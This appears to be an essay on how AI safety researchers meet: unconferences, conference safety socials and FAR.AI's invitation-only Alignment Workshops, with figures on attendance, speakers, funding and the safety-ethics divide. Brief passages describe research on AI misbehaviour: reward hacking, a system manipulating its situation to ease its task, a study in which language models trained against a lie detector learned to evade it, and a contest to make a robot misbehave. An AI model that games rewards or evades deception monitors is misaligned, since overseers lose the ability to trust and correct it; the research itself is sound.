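| 15:30–16:00 | Closing |

Discussions and one-to-ones took up four and a half of the seven hours. Participants could offer to lead a half-hour discussion or give a ten-minute talk, and the organizers welcomed other ideas. They could book one-to-ones and sign up for discussions in an app, and a chat room was open before the event. The lunch session had room for at most nine talks, so participants with something to present were more likely to lead a discussion than give a talk.

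Admission was free, but people had to apply. The organizers called the event private, capped attendance at 100 and gave the exact location only to registered participants. They did not say how they would choose if more than 100 people applied. They advertised that participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and several leading universities had confirmed. This can reassure experienced researchers that the day will be worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many participants were new to safety.

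The late announcement caused problems. One interested researcher replied that the event sounded great in principle but looked vague and last-minute, and before committing wanted evidence that enough people would come. The organizers apologized and added details about the earlier unconferences, but by then the flight the researcher needed had sold out.

### Online unconferences since 2023

There is no known AI Safety Unconference beside NeurIPS after 2022. A Virtual AI Safety Unconference took place in 2023 and again from 23 to 26 May 2024, but it had a different origin. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* credits Linda Linsefors and AI Safety Camp, a program in which people try out safety research, with starting the series. Horizon Omega and AI Safety Camp ran the 2024 edition together, and Horizon Omega considered keeping the name and format going an achievement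 in itself.

For newcomers without a travel budget, an online event is easier to attend than a day in New Orleans. Jobst Heitzig, who led a session in 2024, advertised the unconference to a mailing list on social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. In *Register* (Heitzig, 2024), he called it a "low threshold opportunity" for social choice researchers to get an overview of AI safety and meet people in the field. He was clearly trying to bring in another discipline, although nobody has reported how many people from the list came.

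The online event had 400 registrations in 2024, up from about 280 the year before, but only roughly 60 to 100 of them (15% to 25%) led to participation in the 40 sessions. The event was free, so people could register and then miss it without losing anything. In Melbourne, about two thirds of those who registered turned up.

Only 19 people answered the survey afterwards. Going by the published percentages, one called the event a waste of time, twelve thought it somewhat better than what they would otherwise have done, four thought it significantly better, and two called it a game changer for their career or something else. Respondents made an average of 1.8 new contacts they intended to keep, from which Horizon Omega estimated a total of 30 to 100 for all participants. The lower figure is close to the total the 19 reported. The higher one assumes that other participants did about as well,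 which is doubtful because people who enjoyed an event are probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

The online events had little money. AI Safety Support's fundraising page, *Virtual AI Safety Unconference*, shows $2,345 in donations toward a goal of $10,000. A later grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for the 2024 edition paid for more of the organizers' time and for prizes for the sessions participants liked best.

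The online series only partly replaced the events beside NeurIPS. People had to hear about it and set aside time in May, whereas a machine learning researcher already in New Orleans for NeurIPS could try the unconference for a day without a separate trip. FAR.AI's Vienna unconference was closer to the NeurIPS events in this respect.

### Official safety socials, 2022 to 2026

Lummis also helped run an official social at NeurIPS 2022 with Krueger and Joshua Clymer. In *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022) welcomed anyone "interested in or working on" AI safety, suggested topics such as threat models, governance and interpretability, and recommended the same meeting app as the unconference. Lummis therefore offered two routes into the field in the same week: a day of discussion for up to 100 people who had applied, and a social for anyone with a NeurIPS badge.

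The organizers hoped participants would make friends, find collaborators, and meet people who had read their papers or whose papers they had read. ICML described its 2023 safety social in Honolulu in nearly the same words. Neither description mentions persuading skeptics. The socials were for people with at least some curiosity about safety, including those the Alignment Workshop might overlook because they were neither prominent nor already known to its organizers.

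Krueger and Mantas Mazeika organized the next safety social, for ICLR 2024 in Vienna. *ML Safety Social* (Mazeika and Krueger) reported that similar events in 2023 had drawn more than 150 people at one time at ICML and more than 200 at NeurIPS, so total attendance may have been higher. But these are the organizers' own figures, which they used to promote their next social. FAR.AI's private social in New Orleans drew over 500 people in the same week as the NeurIPS one, so the official program did not necessarily attract the larger crowd.

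ICLR 2025 in Singapore had two safety socials. Rishub Tamirisa and Bhrugu Bharathi ran one of them, *ML Safety Social*, and expected at least 150 people. It had a half-hour panel on the state of safety research, a few questions and then informal conversation. The other, *AI Safety* (Pang and Plueckebaum, 2025), covered a broader range of topics, including government policy, strategy and forecasts of how AI will develop, so someone with no interest in adversarial robustness could have found more to talk about there.

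| Conference | Safety social | Attendance, as the organizers report it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022, New Orleans | ML Safety NeurIPS Social | No figure in the conference listing |
| ICML 2023, Honolulu | Safety social | Over 150 at once |
| NeurIPS 2023, New Orleans | Safety social | Over 200 at once |
| ICLR 2024, Vienna | ML Safety Social | 150 to 300, a range that covers all the 2023 and 2024 events |
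| ICLR 2025, Singapore | ML Safety Social | At least 150 expected |
| ICLR 2025, Singapore | AI Safety | No figure |
| NeurIPS 2025, San Diego | Agents Safety Panel | No figure |
| ICML 2026, Seoul | None devoted to safety | – |

The "Agents Safety Panel" in San Diego looks like a continuation of the same series under a narrower title. Its description (NeurIPS, 2025) opens with the same sentence as that of Tamirisa and Bharathi's social, and the plan for the event is almost identical. A second social the following evening, on evaluating AI agents, also included safety among its topics.

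Anyone with the right badge could attend an official social at ICML 2026. ICML said there was "no waitlist, signup, or separate admission". ICML's *Socials* (2026) lists twelve events, including a chess club and an evening on negotiating pay, but none devoted to AI safety. The closest were a social on cooperative AI, which included safety among several interests, and one on whether decentralized training could prevent a few companies from gaining too much power over AI.

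This absence is hard to interpret because the list shows only accepted events. ICML had suggested AI safety as a theme in its call for socials. Perhaps nobody proposed a safety social, or ICML turned one down or merged it with another proposal. Researchers had not necessarily lost interest, since FAR.AI's workshop and a government forum both took place in Seoul that week. But an ICML badge alone did not give attendees access to an evening event on AI safety in general. San Diego did have an open safety social, though that doesn't show that newcomers went to it.

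### Private events with a lighter door

A private host doesn't have to be selective. The UK AI Security Institute held a social for people attending ICML 2025 in Vancouver. Guests registered online to see the address, which was a 20-minute walk from the convention center. The institute advertised food, drinks and conversation about research and policy. The event page lists 347 people as having gone, though that number may include people who registered but didn't attend. It is higher than any attendance FAR.AI has reported for an Alignment Workshop, except possibly San Diego, for which it gave only "over 300".

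The institute had an obvious reason to welcome a crowd. It said on the event page that it had nearly 90 technical staff, was growing fast, and was hiring research scientists and engineers. A recruiter benefits from meeting people with the right skills who are not yet in the field. The guests may have been more interested in a job than in AI safety, but an engineer who comes for the job and stays in the field still counts as a newcomer.

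The Seoul Forum on AI Safety and Security was a larger event. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT hosted it on 7 and 8 July 2026, starting the day after FAR.AI's workshop. The country's AI Safety Institute and ETRI, a government-funded research institute, organized it, and the partners included Google, Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute. The forum admitted people by application rather than by ICML badge.

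The forum had a set program, which makes it closer to a conference than to an unconference, but participants did more than listen. The second afternoon ended with a contest in which they tried to make a humanoid robot misbehave using only the inputs they gave it. AIM Intelligence (2026), the security company that ran the contest, announced that the forum brought together more than 150 experts from government, universities and industry. This is a partner's publicity figure, and the company did not say how many people applied or how many the organizers turned away.

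### Little time for technical detail

An evening in a crowded room is a poor setting for examining a proof or an experiment. Tamirisa and Bharathi's social lasted 90 minutes, and the panel and questions left less than an hour for conversation, enough to meet about five new people for ten minutes each. Krakovna complained about noise at an event that had whole floors of office space and two-hour sessions, so a conference room with 200 people and a drinks table is unlikely to be better.

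Organizers have responded by adding some structure. Early socials offered suggested topics and an app for arranging one-to-ones. Later ones opened with a panel to give strangers something to talk about. The 2022 unconference went further, with half-hour facilitated discussions and ten-minute lightning talks. Those talks were twice as long as the ones at FAR.AI's Singapore workshop, so invited programs don't always allow more detail.

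The organizers of the socials could also reply that they promised friendships and collaborations, not depth. Two people who discover a shared problem over drinks can work through the mathematics later. This is reasonable, but it makes a social hard to judge on the night, because its value depends on whether those people meet again.

### An unconference depends on who turns up

An unconference has less to advertise than a conventional conference, which can announce its speakers months ahead, so people may wait to see who else is going before they commit. This happened with the Technical AI Safety Unconference in Blackpool, England, in 2019. In the discussion under the announcement, *TAISU*, one person put their chance of going at about 20% but cared mostly about who else would be there. Another promised to come if a couple of other researchers did. The organizer asked whether they were worried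 about the total number of participants or the number of senior ones, and offered to publish the names of those who agreed, with updates every few days.

Publishing names helps people coordinate, but it can't bring in senior researchers who haven't applied. Horizon Omega reached the same conclusion after the 2024 online event and listed inviting more of them as an improvement it wanted to make. FAR.AI starts by inviting senior researchers, which is an advantage for newcomers who hope to learn from them.

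Some unconferences have become stricter about who can attend. The application form for the Blackpool event, also called *TAISU*, required all participants to have had some involvement with AI safety already. Kerrison (2025), in *AI Safety Unconference Melbourne 2025*, offered about 50 places and called the event "highly selective". He wanted people who knew the basics, were working in AI safety or moving into it, and would contribute rather than "just absorb". Participants would still vote on the program on the day. Such rules may well improve the discussions, but they exclude curious outsiders who have never thought about safety, like those who could ask basic questions at OpenAI in 2016.

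Light selection has its own bias, because people can only apply to an event they have heard of. The organizers of the 2023 Melbourne event advertised through existing AI safety networks and mailing lists. They did not collect demographic data, but noticed about eight men for every woman. Most survey respondents found the event respectful and inclusive, but the survey could not reach people who had never received the announcement. Official socials have an advantage because they appear in the conference program, where thousands of researchers who aren't on any safety mailing list can find them.

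## The case against a separate private circuit

Official socials can reach people outside the safety mailing lists, and critics of private events can argue that official venues do the same for research. If AI safety researchers are right about the risks, they need to convince the machine learning researchers who doubt them, thousands of whom already attend the conference. They can present their claims to those doubters at an official workshop or in a main-program paper, but at a private workshop they reach only the people the hosts picked. If the same people keep meeting privately, with money from the same few donors, they may come to treat claims as settled that outsiders would still dispute.

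No critic seems to have made this case in full against the Alignment Workshops. The individual arguments come from people writing about AI safety as a whole, some of whom organize separate meetings themselves.

### What an open call brought to ICLR 2019

ICLR first hosted workshops on single topics in 2019. Viktoriya Krakovna, who had moderated the safety session at OpenAI's unconference, co-organized one called Safe ML. A main goal was to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety (Krakovna, 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*). The near-term group studied faults in existing systems, such as image classifiers that small changes to an image can fool, while the long-term group worried about more capable systems pursuing the wrong goals.

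The organizers divided the subject into three areas that both groups could recognize. Specification, or defining what a system is for, included both fairness and reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Robustness meant withstanding disturbances. Assurance, or monitoring and controlling a system in use, included both privacy and whether people can interrupt the system. Each area had one invited talk and one chosen from the submitted papers.

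The panel on overlaps between these areas was the kind of exchange that critics of private events want. Its main conclusion was that progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem. The panel also connected the two groups' favorite topics, since a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function. But the discussion included a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for long-term ones.

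About 100 people came, more than attended the first Alignment Workshop four years later. The submissions were less balanced than the program. Only 5 of the 35 accepted papers were about long-term safety. Of the other 30, 14 were about adversarial examples, two about fairness and one about privacy. Adversarial examples had also made up half of the near-term submissions. The open call brought in work that the organizers might not have asked for, but much of it came from one popular subfield.

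Whether this was a good result depends on the aim. A critic can point out that researchers with 30 near-term papers shared a program with people who worried about advanced AI, without anyone vetting them for their views. An organizer who wanted a day on alignment would notice that only one paper in seven was about it. Those few papers covered varied topics. David Krueger and his co-authors showed that a learning system can have an incentive to change the situations it faces instead of getting better at its task. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee might wake the owner early because that makes the prediction easier. Clark and Hadfield proposed requiring AI companies to hire private regulators overseen by the government.

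The gatekeepers of official workshops publish their criteria and have to consider proposals from strangers. Someone who isn't invited to a private workshop may never learn why. Defenders of private events can fairly reply that official workshops are selective too. Conferences reject most workshop proposals, and the organizers of accepted workshops choose the invited speakers and the reviewers.

### Safety papers in the main program

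The Alignment Workshops began because alignment and mainstream machine learning had little contact. A 2024 post, *You should go to ML conferences*, suggests that this reason was already weakening. Its author judged about a third of the best-paper winners at ICML to be relevant to safety or alignment, and guessed that the conferences had two to three times as much relevant work on current kinds of AI as someone would find by following LessWrong and other safety forums.

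Later awards are less clear. ICML gave six outstanding paper awards in 2025, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025). One went to a paper on guarantees for predictions in high-stakes uses, and people would disagree about whether to call it safety research or statistics.

ICML's two outstanding papers of 2026 were both about diffusion models, a type of generative AI, and neither was about safety. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) also lists five honorable mentions, including *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and three colleagues. They studied what happens when developers train a language model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity. Some models stayed openly deceptive, while others learned to evade the detector. A strong penalty for being caught helped prevent this if the training also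 kept the model close to its original behavior.

By this count, one of the seven recognized papers in 2026 was about safety. ICML also recognized two position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. One was about the alignment community and the other about deepfake sexual images made without consent. Counting both as safety papers brings the total to three out of nine, again a third. These numbers are too small to show a trend, especially since the program chairs deliberately drew candidates from all eight subject areas.

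One of the position papers is better evidence for critics of a private circuit than any count. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that authorities could misuse techniques for aligning AI systems. The paper won the top award for position papers, so the official program gave prominence to a criticism of the alignment community that its members had not commissioned. A private host could also invite Ball and Hackemann, but would not have to.

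Accepted papers are a broader measure than awards. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The share about safety rose from 0.5% (34 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (1,282 papers) in 2025. About 97% of all the safety papers appeared at mainstream machine learning and language-processing conferences.

Acceptance has been uneven across topics, however. Interpretability, testing models by attacking them, and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3%, were mainly about AI control (ways to limit the damage from a model that may be working against its developers), scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The model that classified the papers assigned each one a single main subject, so some papers on deception may be in other categories. Even so, a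 researcher who wants to spend a day discussing scheming with knowledgeable colleagues would have a reason to look for a private room.

The safety community caused part of this shortage itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites a 2023 post by Krueger on why safety researchers outside universities don't publish at the usual conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. *You should go to ML conferences* describes one result, that machine learning researchers were rediscovering ideas one to five years after the safety community and almost never citing the earlier work. It suggests turning some forum posts into conference papers.

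Safety researchers also have good reasons to avoid the official route. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Some overworked reviewers leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. Gleave said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. These complaints justify sharing results early but not selecting the audience, since a public preprint is at least as fast as a private workshop.

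A better defense is that invited workshops supplement the official program. Gleave, for example, had a paper among the honorable mentions at ICML 2026 in the same week that FAR.AI held its workshop in Seoul, so the private event didn't keep him out of the main program. But others may have treated the private event as a substitute, spending two days with invited colleagues and then skipping the official workshops. No one has published figures on how often this happens.

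Defenders can also argue that senior skeptics come only to small rooms. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Such a skeptic might well avoid being seen by colleagues at an open safety workshop. But a personal invitation to a closed meeting could also look like recruitment, particularly if the guest can't find out beforehand who else is coming. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so hosts have fewer academics to win over than they did in 2023.

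### Shared funders and shared assumptions

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues wrote the best-known academic study of how the safety community sustains itself, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examine the social, intellectual and organizational practices that develop and maintain it. They analyze four of its areas of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view these reinforce one another, so a student can find the ideas, the career advice and the reading within the community.

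Workshops are not among the four, but it is reasonable to infer that they work in the same way, because workshops such as the one in New Orleans also combine social ties with research and recruitment. However, forums and prize competitions are mostly open to strangers, so a community can apparently become close-knit without excluding outsiders.

In a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that as a graduate student at Berkeley she used to meet people with these ideas at academic and industry events on AI, and saw "a tightly clustered community" outside the mainstream. She began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. She said that some computer science professors who wanted to be free from teaching accepted grants without asking what project the money served.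 She also criticized a lack of disclosure, and said that forum users had advised one another not to mention links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the funding.

The funding is still concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to *Transformer*, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. *Transformer* adds that researchers and funders often live and work in the same few places, where people can mistake groupthink for truth. One possible example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language-processing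 researchers complained that newcomers to the subject rarely took part in mainstream conferences and so were reinventing existing methods.

Hendrycks's organization is part of the safety community, so members of that community do disagree in public. They also have practical reasons for being close. Federal agencies have funded little alignment research, which left the field to private donors, and people who know each other can share information quickly. Small invited meetings may still add to the problem if the same people keep attending them. Testing this would require comparing the guest lists with records of who funds whom.

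The official program isn't neutral either. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. Burrell told Hendrix that papers about power in AI had been struggling to get published, so the editors gathered them in a special issue and had the authors help review each other's work. These critics of AI safety had also needed a separate venue for ideas that the usual reviewers resisted, although anyone can read the issue.

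### Co-authors in safety and ethics

The most detailed figures on separation are about the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They used a language model to filter the matches and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper with keywords from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and one with both counted as mixed. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

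The researchers report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their other main results need to be compared with chance, which they estimated by shuffling the safety and ethics labels among the same authors.

| Measure | Actual network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics connections that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
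| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude from the first two rows that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. But the shuffled network depends on its elite almost as much, so most of that dependence comes from the way a few prolific authors connect any research network. The third row is better evidence of a real but moderate gap.

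Just over half of the authors in the network had a mixed record, but the overall figure of 83.1% seems to omit them or assign each of them to a side. It exactly matches the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if there are only two groups.

None of this shows that private workshops caused the gap. The data start in 2020, three years before the first Alignment Workshop, but the main figures combine all the years, so they can't show a change after the workshops began. The data also don't show who attended which event. Researchers who already worked apart may simply have held separate meetings. The workshops were also meant to connect alignment with mainstream machine learning, and could have done that without bringing in any ethics researchers. A proper test would follow the guests' collaborations before and after a workshop and compare them with those of similar researchers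 who weren't invited.

Roytburg and Miller blame the divide on separate conferences, funding and university departments. They recommend joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Sharing a program has not been enough. Silva found that about two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the same mainstream conferences as nearly all the safety papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share venues but talk past each other. They recommend structured disagreement, such as debates and workshops designed to bring opponents together. Either an official or an invitation-only workshop could do this, but inviting people makes it easier to get both sides to attend.

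### The call for other disciplines

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, co-organized a workshop at Stanford to widen the field in this way by bringing AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* gives his argument that "safety" is a normative goal, so setting it takes an understanding of incentives and power in society as well as deep technical work. Engineers can measure whether a model follows a rule, but they can't use that measurement to decide who should set the rule.

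Several speakers showed what other approaches could add. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had also spoken at Safe ML in 2019, argued that the formal case for taking safety seriously also supports broader participation. A system that optimizes an imperfect stand-in for human goals can do harm, so it matters whose goals the designers left out. Shalaleh Rismani proposed a method of hazard analysis that starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the controls a system needs. Ahmed said that shared ideology had helped the safety community grow and spread its ideas, while Hadfield-Menell warned that such uniformity could exclude outsiders.

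Silva gives an example of what a narrow field can miss. Several studies found that toxicity filters and other safety measures harmed speakers of African American English, but their authors presented the work as ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the abstract, partly because the study's definitions class most work on social bias as ethics. But all of these papers had passed peer review at open conferences, so moving private discussions into the official program would not by itself bring in the missing subjects.

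Funding has the same effect. The handbook chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes philanthropy in this area as unusually focused on technical problems over social ones. A host who depends on those donors might find it easier to justify inviting another interpretability researcher than a sociologist, whether the event is private or official.

Lazar's own remedy was a separate meeting, the Stanford workshop, held outside the three machine learning conferences. Afterwards, he and other participants began planning more events like it. The workshop's organizers published a full report.

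## Who gets in

A host who wants philosophers or sociologists to attend has to find them, or at least admit them when they ask. For the Alignment Workshops, FAR.AI publishes the form people fill in and the names of many speakers, but not its criteria or guest lists.

### From the form to an invitation

Prospective attendees and speakers use the same form, according to FAR.AI's *Events* page. On the *Events Expression of Interest Form*, they give their position, employer and type of institution, pick the category closest to their work, and tick the events that interest them. FAR.AI also asks for a Google Scholar link, which it marks as "highly preferred", and a LinkedIn page or website if they have one.

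Applicants then describe their experience, their interest in alignment, their research and the questions they hope to make progress on. They also say whether they currently do AI safety research and what most holds them back from doing more. Giving a region is optional.

FAR.AI tells applicants three times on the form not to expect a reply. It may get in touch if it thinks someone's background and interests suit an event, but applicants who hear nothing can't tell whether they were rejected or nobody has read their form yet. FAR.AI presumably invites many speakers and senior researchers directly, and it has not said how many guests come by each route.

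The preference for a Google Scholar profile favors people who publish. A regulator or security engineer may not have one, and would then have to make their case in a few sentences. FAR.AI might use the question about current safety research either to find newcomers or to screen them out.

Organizers of other invitation-only events have been clearer about how to get in. FAR.AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative planned to review applications for their September 2026 workshop on a rolling basis, according to *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) advertised the institute's invite-only meeting in London on a chat forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including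 people who had never done so, and he offered some travel support.

### A newcomer in London

Kyung Eun Lim's *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) gives an applicant's account of the London workshop of March 2026. Lim had worked in physics research and then on machine learning in industry, and entered AI safety through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. She puts the fellowship's acceptance rate at less than 1%. FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop, and she knew of about four who were invited. If both of those figures are right, about 27 fellows applied.

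Guests used an app called Swapcard, which listed everyone attending and let them book meetings. Lim received invitations to meet before the workshop began, and had three or four scheduled one-to-ones a day and many more conversations over coffee and meals. She also went to a discussion group on interpretability and to the talks, which gave her a quick survey of the field.

Lim's project was about "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Some methods may only keep the knowledge out of the model's answers. Testing those answers can't show whether the knowledge is gone or just hidden, so Lim wanted a measure based on the model's internals. She asked many people why researchers usually study a model's activations, which change with every input, when its weights stay fixed after training. Some preferred activations. Others saw drawbacks in both and asked what exactly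 she was trying to find out, which she found more useful than any direct answer.

Two people separately sent Lim to the same researcher, who had thought about the problem for longer than she had and gave her feedback as if he were reviewing a paper. She met another researcher over coffee, who shared a paper in progress and suggested that Lim get in touch after the fellowship about a possible collaboration.

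Lim thinks selection helped. Everyone had passed a certain bar, so guests started with some trust in one another, and senior researchers were willing to talk to a beginner.

This is only one example, from someone who got in, and people who never heard back have less reason to write about it. ERA had already done much of the selecting, with more than 100 applicants for each place, so FAR.AI took little risk in inviting ERA's fellows. A physicist with the same skills but no fellowship might have had a much smaller chance. Nobody outside FAR.AI can check this, because it has not published an overall acceptance rate, and Lim's 15% covers a single group of applicants.

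Her account also dates from the month of the workshop, too early to know whether the collaboration would happen. It does show that the workshops admit some people who are new to the field, and that at least one of them got a lot out of it.

### Program committees from Vienna to Seoul

FAR.AI names a program committee for most of its workshops but does not say whether the members choose the guests, the speakers or only the themes. The names still show whose contacts FAR.AI could draw on.

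The *Vienna Alignment Workshop* page lists five members: Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, Nitarshan Rajkumar of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Robert Trager of Oxford, Brad Knox of the University of Texas and Adam Gleave. All five worked in Britain or the United States. Knox and Gleave had spoken in New Orleans seven months earlier, and Phuong and Trager spoke in Vienna.

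The Seoul committee had only two members, Kimin Lee of KAIST and Xudong Pan of Fudan University. Gleave, who had sat on the committees for Vienna, Santa Cruz, Singapore and San Diego, was not on it. FAR.AI chose two researchers based in Asia for Seoul, whereas its earlier committee members had mostly come from Britain and North America. An exception was Ponnurangam Kumaraguru of IIIT Hyderabad in India, who was one of the four members for Singapore.

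At the Santa Cruz workshop, however, Lee had presented a safety test for AI agents on mobile phones, according to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*. This is a common path onto a committee. Apart from Gleave, 15 people have served on the five committees for Vienna, Santa Cruz, Singapore, San Diego and Seoul, and eight of them had already spoken at an earlier workshop. It makes sense to ask people who know the event, but it also means that past guests help shape the next one.

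### How many speakers had spoken before

FAR.AI's speaker lists allow a rough test of whether the same people keep coming back. The count below follows three rules:

- It includes everyone whom FAR.AI names, on the event page or in its written account, as giving a talk or sitting on a panel. People who only moderated or interviewed are left out, and nobody counts twice at the same workshop.
- A returning speaker is anyone on the list for an earlier Alignment Workshop. For the first one, in San Francisco, the list comes from the forum post *Alignment workshop talks*, which names 25 speakers.
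- Employers are the ones FAR.AI gives. If it gives more than one, the first counts.

| Workshop | Speakers named | Had spoken at any earlier workshop | Had spoken at the previous workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 2023 | 37 | 8 (22%) | 8 (22%) |
| Vienna, 2024 | 23 | 5 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Santa Cruz, 2024 | 31 | 7 (23%) | 1 (3%) |
| Singapore, 2025 | 30 | 7 (23%) | 3 (10%) |
| San Diego, 2025 | 36 | 13 (36%) | 5 (14%) |
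| London, 2026 | 36 | 10 (28%) | 4 (11%) |
| Seoul, 2026 | 26 | 12 (46%) | 5 (19%) |

At each workshop, most speakers were new to the program. The eight workshops had 182 different speakers, 140 of whom appeared only once. The most frequent speaker was Stephen Casper, who studies how to attack and safeguard AI models and has spoken at every workshop since New Orleans.

The growing pool of former speakers could explain the rise to 46% in Seoul, even if the workshops aren't becoming more closed to newcomers. The pool grew from 25 before New Orleans to 168 before Seoul, so more former speakers would turn up even if the organizers chose in the same way as before. The last column avoids this problem by counting only speakers from the previous workshop, and it shows no steady rise.

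The other explanation is the format. FAR.AI's account of the day, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, mentions no lightning talks, which can be an easier way in for newcomers. In *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2 of the 19 lightning speakers had spoken before, compared with 7 of the 15 people who gave longer talks (47%, almost the same share as in Seoul).

Some new speakers were not new to AI safety. Stuart Russell had warned about the risks of AI for years before his first listed appearance, in Vienna, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had long worked on alignment before his, in London. Some people may also have spoken earlier without being listed. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* mentions more than 40 presentations, but that account and the event page, *Singapore Alignment Workshop*, together name only 30 speakers.

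### Where the speakers work

FAR.AI lists employers for every speaker at the last three workshops, but it omits too many speakers' employers for New Orleans, Vienna and Singapore to allow a fair count.

| Workshop | Companies | Universities and academic institutes | Government | Nonprofits and other independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 10 (28%) | 15 (42%) | 4 (11%) | 7 (19%) |
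| London | 10 (28%) | 12 (33%) | 5 (14%) | 9 (25%) |
| Seoul | 4 (15%) | 9 (35%) | 3 (12%) | 10 (38%) |

No sector, including AI companies, has a majority, but the mix is narrower than the table suggests. All 12 government speakers came from bodies set up to deal with AI: eight from the UK institute, three from the EU's AI Office and one from South Korea's AI safety institute. None came from a labor ministry, a competition authority or a court. Three of the ten people from independent groups in Seoul worked for FAR.AI itself.

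Location had more effect on which countries were represented. In Seoul, four of the 26 speakers worked for organizations in Asia: Alibaba, Fudan, Tsinghua and the Korean institute. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* lists two of 36, Yisen Wang of Peking University and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. London had none. Asian organizations were probably better represented in Singapore, but this can't be confirmed from FAR.AI's lists because employers are missing.

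Even the Seoul event was not very international by the standards of a machine learning conference. About half of its speakers worked for organizations based in the United States, whereas Americans made up 24% of ICLR's participants in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because organizers choose speakers more carefully than conferences choose their participants. Only one speaker, Myuhng-Joo Kim of the AI safety institute, worked in South Korea. The program committee consisted of one Korean and one Chinese researcher, so a larger share of local speakers would not have been surprising.

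Speakers are also a small minority of the guests, and the count leaves out everyone else. The 26 speakers in Seoul were about 13% of the nearly 200 people there. Lim, for example, was a newcomer who attended in London without giving a talk. The published lists don't show whether the audience included many people like her or consisted largely of regulars who no longer need to present their work.

### One percent of ICML

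Admission rules have little effect on how many conference attendees a workshop reaches, because there are so few places. FAR.AI's Seoul workshop was about 1% of the size of ICML, so even if every guest had been a newcomer from ICML, about 99 out of 100 people at the conference would have missed it. A lottery for the same places would have left out just as many.

The workshop could not have introduced most machine learning researchers to AI safety, so the argument for it depends on inviting people who will influence others. A professor with 20 doctoral students may help a young field more than 20 random conference attendees would. But the organizers have to judge who is influential, and they are likely to do this best for the places and subjects they already know.

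### Money, visas and the host city

Cost may keep some invited people away. Tickets for San Diego were advertised in tiers from $250 to $1,300, but FAR.AI's event page, *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, lists no price, so the figure is unconfirmed. Neither that page nor those for New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and Seoul mention fee waivers or travel support, though FAR.AI may have helped some guests privately. A company could easily pay $1,300, but a student from abroad might not be able to afford $250 on top of a flight and hotel. Without knowing who paid which tier, it is hard to judge how many people the price kept away.

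Some organizers publish their terms for financial support. The Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops in Berkeley, Boston and Oxford, gives all participants free food and lodging and can also pay for economy flights, trains and buses. According to *Our travel support policy*, asking for travel money does not lower an applicant's chance of admission, but the project may admit someone and still refuse the money.

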